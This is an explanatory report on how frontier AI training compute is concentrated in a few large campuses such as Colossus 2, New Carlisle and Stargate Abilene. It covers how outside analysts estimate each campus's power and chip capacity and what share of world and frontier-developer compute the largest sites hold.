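# Concentration of frontier AI training compute in a few large campuses

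## What a training campus is and why its location matters

A training campus is a group of neighboring data-center buildings where an AI developer trains models on very large numbers of specialized processors. The biggest need more than a gigawatt of electricity, which is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Each costs tens of billions of dollars. Most are in the United States, where a few frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) use them to train the most capable general-purpose models.

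Concentrating so much capacity in so few places matters to anyone who wants to forecast, protect or regulate AI development. They need to know what share of the world's AI computing these sites hold, why developers built this way, and whether those reasons will last. They also need to know what a storm, a grid fault or an attacker could disable, and how much a government can observe from outside a site or verify by inspecting it. Answering these questions requires a few ideas from computing and electricity supply, and knowing which company does what at a site.

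### Why the chips sit together

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, which are set by training. The training software feeds in a batch of text or other data, has the model predict a missing piece (usually the next fragment of a word), measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It then repeats the process with fresh data. Running the finished model to answer users or do tasks is called inference. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* contrasts training, an expensive one-time job, with inference, a round-the-clock demand that grows with every user and query. "One-time" applies only to a single training run, since developers start new runs continually.

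Both jobs use AI chips, processors that carry out many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI mainly use Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon have their own designs, the TPU and Trainium. A single chip would take far too long to train a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train xAI's Grok 4.

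Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange large amounts of data. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. At the end of each step, the groups average their proposed changes to the parameters and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, each group's set of changes is two terabytes, and the exchange happens at every step of a run that lasts weeks or months. Chips within a group exchange even more data. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of it and the chips pass intermediate results back and forth many times per step. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest one has sent its results, so a slow link or a batch of older processors can leave thousands of newer chips idle.

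Engineers respond by packing the chips tightly. Nvidia's standard NVL72 rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center typically uses, according to Epoch AI. Air alone cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and large cooling units release the heat outdoors. Keeping the chips at one site also helps, because links between distant buildings add points of failure and a developer that builds in one place needs only one set of regulatory approvals. But several sites can use spare electricity that no single site could get, so developers keep working on training runs that span campuses.

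*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's xAI, ran into latency, or delay in data transmission, when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 campus in Memphis, Tennessee, to two others more than ten miles away. Aging network equipment and a mix of Nvidia chip generations made the problem worse. Distance was probably the smaller part of the problem, because a signal in optical fiber travels roughly 200,000 kilometers a second and covers ten miles in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while a training step on a frontier model usually lasts seconds. Colossus 1 was Grok's original training cluster, and the company reported jobs running on more than 150,000 GPUs there in February 2025, a date from Epoch AI's timeline of the buildout, *Colossus 1*. This history is hard to reconcile with a Tom's Hardware headline claiming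 that the mixed design could not train Grok.

A campus's distance from its customers hardly matters. A reply from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while the model may take ten seconds to generate it. Developers can therefore build far from any city, and in practice they build where they can get power. Of the sites Epoch AI covers, 15 are in Texas, 7 each are in Ohio and Virginia, and 4 each are in Nebraska and Iowa.

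A campus's location also determines which officials have authority over it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI powered its larger Memphis campus, Colossus 2, with gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval would come faster there. Once built, a campus stays in place. Epoch AI measured Colossus 1 at 0.39 square kilometers including its substations, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 3.5, and Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana at 11. One tornado or one inspection team can cover an area of that size, but not computing spread across hundreds of ordinary data centers.

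### The units

Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator. It calls such a site an "AI data center", but *campus* is clearer because a data center can also be a single building. The definition does not require a network between the buildings, so a campus can contain more than one *cluster*, a set of chips with connections fast enough to let them work on one job. Colossus 2, for example, began with a cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and then added a second cluster of 110,000 newer GB300s. A campus's total computing power is therefore an upper limit on that of any single cluster there.

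A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while *FLOP/s*, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. Laws and news reports sometimes confuse the two. Training Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, each capable of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in total.

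Chips vary so much in speed that a chip count alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert it into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the speed at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that most frontier training runs are thought to use, and puts one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Colossus 1 has a peak of 5.46 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 276,000 H100e. It has fewer physical chips, about 230,000, because each of its 30,000 newer B200s counts as roughly two and a half H100s. Its 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s count as one each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which counts as about 2.3. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, not memory or network, so a campus can have a large H100e figure even if its hardware is awkward to use as a whole, as Colossus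 1 does.

Power figures also depend on what they include. Epoch AI distinguishes four nested layers: the GPUs, the servers containing them, all the computing equipment (*IT power*), and the whole facility, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses (*total facility power*). For 100 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI assumes by default 120 megawatts of facility power at a hyperscaler such as Google or Amazon and 140 elsewhere. Companies seldom specify which layer they mean. SpaceX described the first Colossus 2 cluster as having about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets this as server power and converts it to 239 megawatts of IT power. At the default ratio of 1.4, the whole facility would use about 335 megawatts, 60 percent more than the figure SpaceX gave.

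*Utilization* is the fraction of peak speed that a training run achieves in practice, since chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. A single H100 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 8,000 years to perform the operations used to train Grok 4. At an illustrative utilization of 40 percent, it would need about 20,000 years. Campus statistics often include average electricity consumption, which Epoch AI puts at 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. This percentage does not measure utilization, because chips keep drawing power while they wait.

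### The five largest campuses

These are Epoch AI's estimates as of 30 November 2026, which it derives from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Campus | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
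| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The campuses rank differently by IT power than by computing capacity. New Carlisle has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. It provides about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene, presumably because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips and Oracle does not. The gap between fourth and fifth place in the last column is too small to be meaningful, because Epoch AI gives its estimates of IT power an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

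No Google campus is on the list, although Google DeepMind is among the five developers that Epoch AI believes have the most computing capacity. A company can have a lot of compute without keeping it all in one place, so the size of the top sites and their owners' total compute have to be measured separately.

The figures also go out of date quickly. In mid-2024 the leading sites had about 100,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several owners have held it. Land clearing at Colossus 2 began in February 2025, and by June 2026 the campus had an estimated 1,112,000 H100e. The November figure is a third higher.

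### Owner, operator and user

A company named in the table may not own the chips at its campus. Up to three parties share a campus. The chip owner has paid for the processors, the site operator runs the buildings, power and cooling, and the model developer decides what the chips compute. At "OpenAI Stargate Abilene", Crusoe is the builder and site operator, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI is the developer. Meta fills more than one of these roles at its own campuses. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the capacity they use from cloud companies. Google rents out a large part of its own capacity or assigns it to other purposes, so Google DeepMind cannot use that part.

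"Training campus" describes how a site is used, and that use can change quickly, as it did at Colossus 1. xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in April 2024, had 100,000 H100s running by September, and used the site for Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor, took over the use of the entire site. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs and said that it would serve subscribers to its Claude models, which is inference. SpaceXAI still owns the chips, and SpaceX supplies the capacity as a cloud service, but within weeks what had once been the largest known AI site in the world had a new user and a new main purpose.

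The separation also became less clear. When the deal became public, Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would keep using Colossus 2. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in a share-sale filing, excerpted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and that its agreements with Anthropic covered capacity at both campuses. By August, Epoch AI listed three users at Colossus 2: Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

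Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. The commitment has since grown, and payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Anthropic may leave on 90 days' notice once fixed periods expire in January and March 2027.

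The name attached to a campus on a map is therefore weak evidence of who is training what there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about cloud systems, which customers can use remotely. Even careful records can mislead. Epoch AI's history of record-holding sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, twenty months before the rental, because it attaches the present user to the past entry. The contract that would settle the matter is often secret. A government may have to ask the operator for the megawatts, the owner for the chip inventory, and the developer whether the job on those chips is a training run, since the developer knows that best.

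## Finding and measuring a campus from public evidence

Owners seldom publish the capacity of a campus, so the megawatts and H100-equivalents given above for the five largest are estimates that Epoch AI makes from mostly public evidence. Its researchers find each site, estimate how much electricity its computers can use, infer which chips are installed, convert the chips into computing capacity, and work out when each building started up. An error at one stage carries into the next.

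### Finding the site

Most leads come from company announcements, local news, social media and other people's databases. Epoch AI already had the Stargate campus in Abilene in an older list of GPU clusters, and it first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its researchers knew little more than the county, Madison, so they searched satellite images of it, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there from an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, they also found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

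Some sites can be found before anyone pours concrete. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, claim to have identified more than two gigawatts of new SpaceX sites on 14 September 2026, before any data hall was built. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells such findings to subscribers, so they have a reason to advertise their successes.

Many proposed campuses are never built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that half of all proposed data centers above 100 megawatts will be built and that half of those will reach their planned power. Epoch AI therefore lists a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and looks for at least roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full size, with a lower threshold outside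 the United States.

### Reading images and permits

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, apart from the equipment around it. Analysts look for cooling units (rectangular boxes with fans on top), a row of diesel backup generators, and a substation. In China the substation is often indoors, but the cables coming out of it are still visible. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and when roofs went on. Counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better.

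Permits provide details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application often includes blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. Operators commonly install enough backup generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so the generators' total capacity is a useful clue to the site's power capacity. But at the largest AI campuses, backup capacity is increasingly far below peak load.

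Permits can also be missing. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that xAI used truck-mounted gas turbines to bypass the grid and the permitting process. A supplier's accounts can help in such cases. SemiAnalysis examined the order book of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out turbines, and found that xAI accounted for 67 percent of it, or 1,140 megawatts. About 240 megawatts were at Colossus 1, and the other 900 were an early sign of how large Colossus 2 would become.

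### From equipment to IT power

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate for the site is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

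The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 megawatts at the industry standard of 3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton and 4,396 watts per ton.

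The researchers have been able to check the model against a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and it came very close in both. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere between half and double the model's figure, although the researchers have not seen errors that large in practice. Where they had some other reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. However, they had tuned the model on the same data, so it may do worse on new sites. The analyst also has to identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious outdoor fans.

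A known chip count gives a more reliable answer:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

SpaceX's share-sale filing gave 210 and 220 megawatts for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, and more than 400 for a planned expansion of at least 220,000 processors. Together these make about 830 megawatts of server power. Multiplying by 1.14 to include computing equipment outside the AI servers gives 946 megawatts of IT power. Because the expansion was only a plan in the filing, Epoch AI checked it against images from June 2026. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900, close enough to 946 for Epoch AI to conclude that the expansion had happened.

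### From power to computing capacity

In most cases nobody outside the companies knows which chips are in a building. Epoch AI infers the type from its records of which company owned which chips at the time, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. If a Google building opened in early 2026, for instance, the researchers assume a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. Two more formulas complete the conversion:

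Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that surround each AI chip. For chips not made by Nvidia, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power.

Misreading Nvidia's labels can double the result in two ways. Nvidia's data sheets normally list a speed that chips reach only with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, so an analyst has to halve the number. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, but companies that report a number of GB200s usually mean the number of GPUs, so counting two GPUs for each one would usually double the total.

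Assumptions about which chips a campus uses can affect its estimated computing capacity more than the power estimate does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision on 6 November 2026 to the entry for a Huawei campus in Wuhu, China. The power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 megawatts, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 H100e to 53,000. Epoch AI had previously assumed that the campus held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It now assumes a mix of four chip types, and nearly half of the chips are Nvidia H20s, a slower model made for the Chinese market.

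### A worked example: Huawei Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is small enough to follow building by building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* provides the dates and running totals, and subtracting each total from the next gives each building's contribution.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power added (MW) | Capacity added (H100e) | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
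| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | Finished structure, moving fans |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 | Moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 | Finished structure, moving fans |
| **Running in November 2026** | | **170** | **81,000** | |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 | 23,000 | Local government notice |
| 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 | 37,000 | Typical construction time |

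Work began in three zones in October 2023. The North Zone never got enough cooling for AI chips, so it does not count.

Dating a building means deciding when it started operating, which can be long after it looks finished. A satellite camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI treats these smears as a sign that the cooling is on. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, and most of the paving and landscaping around it was done by June. In March 2026 the towers were in place, but there was no water vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building. The researchers first saw cars parked in front and smears on the fans in May, 15 months after the rest of the structure was complete.

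The three working buildings at Horinger hold an estimated 104,700 Ascend 910C chips and 7,700 older 910Bs. These 112,400 chips share 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.5 kilowatts each. Their combined peak speed is 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 0.72 per chip. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2.

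The share of racks in use is especially uncertain. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area. If these buildings were full, they would hold about a third more chips than estimated. The capital cost estimate of $6.4 billion is even rougher, because Epoch AI applies the same rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power to every site, regardless of which chips it uses.

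The two future dates rest on different evidence. For Building 2, the local government announced a completion filing in September 2026, and Epoch AI added three months for installing servers. For Building 6, which was still under construction in August, Epoch AI averaged the time that earlier buildings at Horinger had taken with the 550 days estimated for a similar building at Wuhu. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators. At the same occupancy rate, it would hold about 75,600 Ascend 950DT chips, each with roughly half the computing capacity of an H100. Once both buildings are running, the campus would have twice its present power but only about 1.7 times its present computing capacity.

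### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, which puts Horinger between 121 and 238 megawatts. For computing capacity, also with 80 percent confidence, it uses a factor of 1.3 at sites that have held the size record and 1.5 elsewhere, so Horinger's range is 54,000 to 122,000 H100e. It allows an error of three months in the start date at record sites and six months at others. Record sites have narrower ranges because they get more research and publicity, and the owner of Colossus 1 and 2 disclosed its chip types and counts. The true value should still fall outside the range about one time in five, and the correction at Wuhu was a factor of 1.8.

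Old measurements are another source of error. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, second to New Carlisle. That figure was an estimate for mid-June, almost five months earlier, and construction had continued since then. By 30 November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and ranked it first.

Campuses can also reach forecast levels later than expected. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100e that month, but the changelog shows the campus passing that level on 19 October. Epoch AI also expected Meta's Prometheus to reach 840,000 in August and about a million by October, but the estimate at the end of November was 770,000. Epoch AI generates the changelog automatically, and the increases logged for Abilene on 1 November and for Anthropic's Lake Mariner site on 31 October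 fall on exactly the dates forecast in June. Those two entries may repeat the forecast without any new observation.

Epoch AI's database is missing many sites. Epoch estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. This incomplete coverage limits what anyone can conclude from the database about concentration. Campuses below 100 megawatts attract less news and are easier to miss. The researchers have also searched less thoroughly outside the United States, where permits may not be online. These gaps arise even without concealment, and a deliberately hidden site would be harder to find.

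Even rough estimates can expose a large exaggeration. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site had too little cooling to run its reported 550,000 GPUs at full power, even in winter. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) puts the cooling capacity at about 350 megawatts. Even if that figure were too low by a factor of 1.4, it would be well short of a gigawatt. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. By its own later estimates, IT power was 490 megawatts in April and 946 in mid-June, so the forecast was roughly right.

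### Why trackers disagree

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 5,000 facilities, compared with Epoch AI's 99 sites. SemiAnalysis draws on property records, permits, data on power use and public-records requests, and uses software to analyze satellite images. Unlike Epoch AI, it can rank several campuses in one region as a single "AI supercomputer" if fast network links join them.

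Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares the results at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis ranked Google's groups of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, as the top two and New Carlisle fourth. Epoch AI, which lists the Google sites separately, expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach a gigawatt.

Grouping explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI lists three Google sites in the Omaha area (Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs East), and in January 2026 their combined capacity was about 240,000 H100e, half of New Carlisle's. SemiAnalysis evidently includes more of Google's capacity there. Its totals cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. It credited the Columbus group with more than a gigawatt, of which only about 500 megawatts was for AI. A regional group is the more useful unit when a developer can train across several campuses, while a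 single campus is more useful for assessing storm risk or planning inspections.

The trackers also disagree about individual sites. According to *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026), SemiAnalysis estimated that Colossus 2 had 0.4 gigawatts in January 2026 and could reach 2.4 by the end of the year. The year-end projection is nearly double Epoch AI's figure for 30 November. SemiAnalysis bases its projection on how fast SpaceX is installing power equipment, which can be in place before the chips.

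Some estimates differ only because they measure different things. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, which draws on images from May 2026, puts Colossus 2 at about 1,300 megawatts, which is the capacity of the generators on site. Dividing that by 1.4, the usual ratio of facility power to IT power, gives about 930 megawatts of IT power, close to Epoch AI's estimate for June.

Other disputes are harder to settle from outside. Bloomberg, using data from the research firm Sightline Climate, reported that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis answered that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers. Epoch AI covers far fewer sites but posts its calculations for each one, so readers can check its work more easily.

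### How fast the record grows

With enough dated estimates, an analyst can measure how quickly the largest site is growing. Epoch AI got its seven-month doubling time for computing capacity by fitting an exponential curve to the ten successive records since August 2024. The curve rises 3.3-fold a year. To test the effect of errors, the researchers randomly shifted the data 1,000 times and refitted the curve each time. Most results were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems up to early 2025. That is within the simulated range, so these figures do not establish that growth has sped up.

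Electrical capacity has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The gap between the two rates implies that computing capacity per megawatt rose by roughly 40 percent a year, though this is only approximate because the site with the most power does not always have the most computing capacity.

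In June Epoch AI predicted that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the size of the largest site to return to its trend around the end of that year, when Meta's Hyperion and a campus that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would open. On 30 October Epoch AI cut its forecast for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million, after naming Meta as the probable owner of the chips and assuming that some of them would be B300s instead of the newer Nvidia Rubin chips.

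### What only utilities and governments can see

All these methods measure capacity, while a utility's meter shows how much electricity a campus actually uses from hour to hour. The utility therefore knows whether a finished building is busy, half empty or idle, as well as how much power the owner has requested and by what date. Most of this information stays in the files of utilities and their regulators, but a little becomes public. The grid operator MISO has announced large new loads, and Epoch AI used a notice from the Memphis utility about power requests for Colossus 2.

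A grid meter is less useful where a campus generates its own electricity. Cleanview found that the Colossus sites ran mainly on gas turbines and batteries, and that only Colossus 1 had grid power. For such sites, the gas supplier's delivery records would be a better guide to electricity use.

A government can learn more because it can compel answers. Customs records show which chips entered the country, and the government could order the owner to disclose the serial numbers, the share of racks in use and the rental contracts. At Wuhu, a chip inventory would have prevented an error of more than 40,000 H100e.

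## Calculating the share held by the largest campuses

At the end of 2025, the five largest campuses that Epoch AI tracked held about a tenth of the world's working AI computing capacity. That same capacity made up about a quarter of what the five frontier developers were using.

That numerator, 1.65 million H100e, is the sum of each campus's last recorded level before 2026: 470,000 at New Carlisle, 370,000 at Fairwater Atlanta, 280,000 each at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and 250,000 at Abilene. Meta's Prometheus was last recorded in 2025 at 92,000, in October, and next at 410,000, on 18 January 2026. If the new capacity was already running on 31 December, Prometheus replaces Abilene in the sum and the total rises to 1.81 million.

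### Share of the world's capacity

Nobody has counted every data center, so the estimate of the world total starts from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. It leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though retirements matter little because most of the stock is less than two years old. For most chip types, the error range extends to a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

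Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Older articles give a lower number. The first edition of the sales database had just over 15 million, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that edition to 8 January.

Some of those 20 million were not yet running at the end of 2025. The campus figures include only running capacity, so the denominator should too, which requires allowing for the time between sale and first use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it said installation took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the hardware, for instance when it sells to a server manufacturer first. If the lag is one quarter, the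 stock running at the end of 2025 equals everything sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, the stock is about 12 million.

The five campuses therefore held 8 percent of all chips sold. Their share of working capacity was 10 percent with the shorter lag and 14 percent with the longer one. Epoch AI uses 16 million as its reference case, so 10 percent is the best single estimate.

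### Share of what frontier developers use

Most AI chips do other work, such as ranking advertisements, running smaller companies' models or serving cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much capacity each of the five frontier developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last two columns compare those estimates with the largest campus on record for each developer at that date.

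| Developer | Capacity used (H100e) | 90% interval | Largest tracked campus (H100e) | Share of developer's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | up to 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | New Albany, 210,000 | up to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Temple, 170,000 | up to 17% |
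| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Colossus 1 or 2, 280,000 each | 46% each |

"Up to" marks campuses that the developer may have shared with other users. The central estimates add up to 6.13 million H100e, and 1.65 million is 27 percent of that. The share would be 39 percent if all five estimates were at the bottom of their ranges and 19 percent if all were at the top. All five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million and the share between 22 and 32 percent. Microsoft also used Fairwater Atlanta, and attributing half of that campus to Microsoft would lower the central estimate of the share to 24 percent.

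The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis because the company disclosed its total power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats these figures as probably IT power and divides them among the Nvidia chips on sale at the time, giving about 890 H100e per megawatt. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

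The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo from its rival OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or if its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper. The table gives a wide range because of this uncertainty.

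The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend on how their parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini model. The other half supports both DeepMind and unrelated products. Outside analysts thought that frontier AI and recommendation systems had about equal shares of Meta's chips in mid-2025, before Meta put more weight on frontier AI.

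The share also depends on whether the total includes the capacity that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI counts this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by as much as a quarter, and an increase of that size would lower the five campuses' share of the total to 25 percent.

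The figures above do not separate training from other uses of compute. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 capacity for inference and half for research and development (R&D), which includes training. If all five developers split their capacity the same way, R&D had about 3.1 million H100e. The five largest campuses could have supplied at most 54 percent of that, and only if they ran no inference. Training final models is only part of R&D, and in 2024 OpenAI used most of its R&D compute for experiments.

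### Repeating the calculation for November 2026

The five largest campuses held 4.85 million H100e by 30 November 2026. Their share cannot be calculated from totals for the end of 2025, because capacity more than doubled in the eleven months between. Using those totals would wrongly give 30 percent of the 16 million H100e working at the end of 2025, or 79 percent of the developers' 6.13 million.

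The latest complete world total is for the end of 2025, so a November figure has to be extrapolated in one of two ways.

1. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Over eleven months that is a factor of 2.4, which turns 16 million H100e into 38 million.
2. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26 percent a quarter. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e, the difference between 20 and 16 million. The next three quarters would then add 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million. With a one-quarter lag, the chips at work at the end of November are those sold by the end of August, or about 37 million H100e.

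The five largest campuses hold about 13 percent of either total. The share would be 17 percent with a two-quarter lag and 10 percent with no lag.

An increase from 10 to 13 percent is plausible, since the top five campuses grew 2.9-fold while the world total grew about 2.4-fold. The evidence is weak, though, because counting Prometheus at its January level would raise the earlier share to 11 percent, and ordinary errors in the site estimates could account for the rest of the increase.

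Estimating the largest campuses' share of the five developers' capacity requires an even rougher extrapolation. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites imply that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their capacity during 2026. If they were on that path in November and the other three developers grew only as fast as the world total, the five would be using about 18 million H100e. The largest campuses would have 27 percent of that, the same share as before. If all five developers had quadrupled their capacity, the share would be 22 percent.

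### Why the tracked sites make a poor denominator

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in late November 2026, of which the top five had 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent. This share is the easiest to calculate, but it is too high because the denominator leaves out more than half of the world's capacity. Multiplying 28 percent by the estimated coverage of 46 percent gives 13 percent again. With the 90 percent interval for coverage, 30 to 79 percent, the result could range from 8 to 22 percent.

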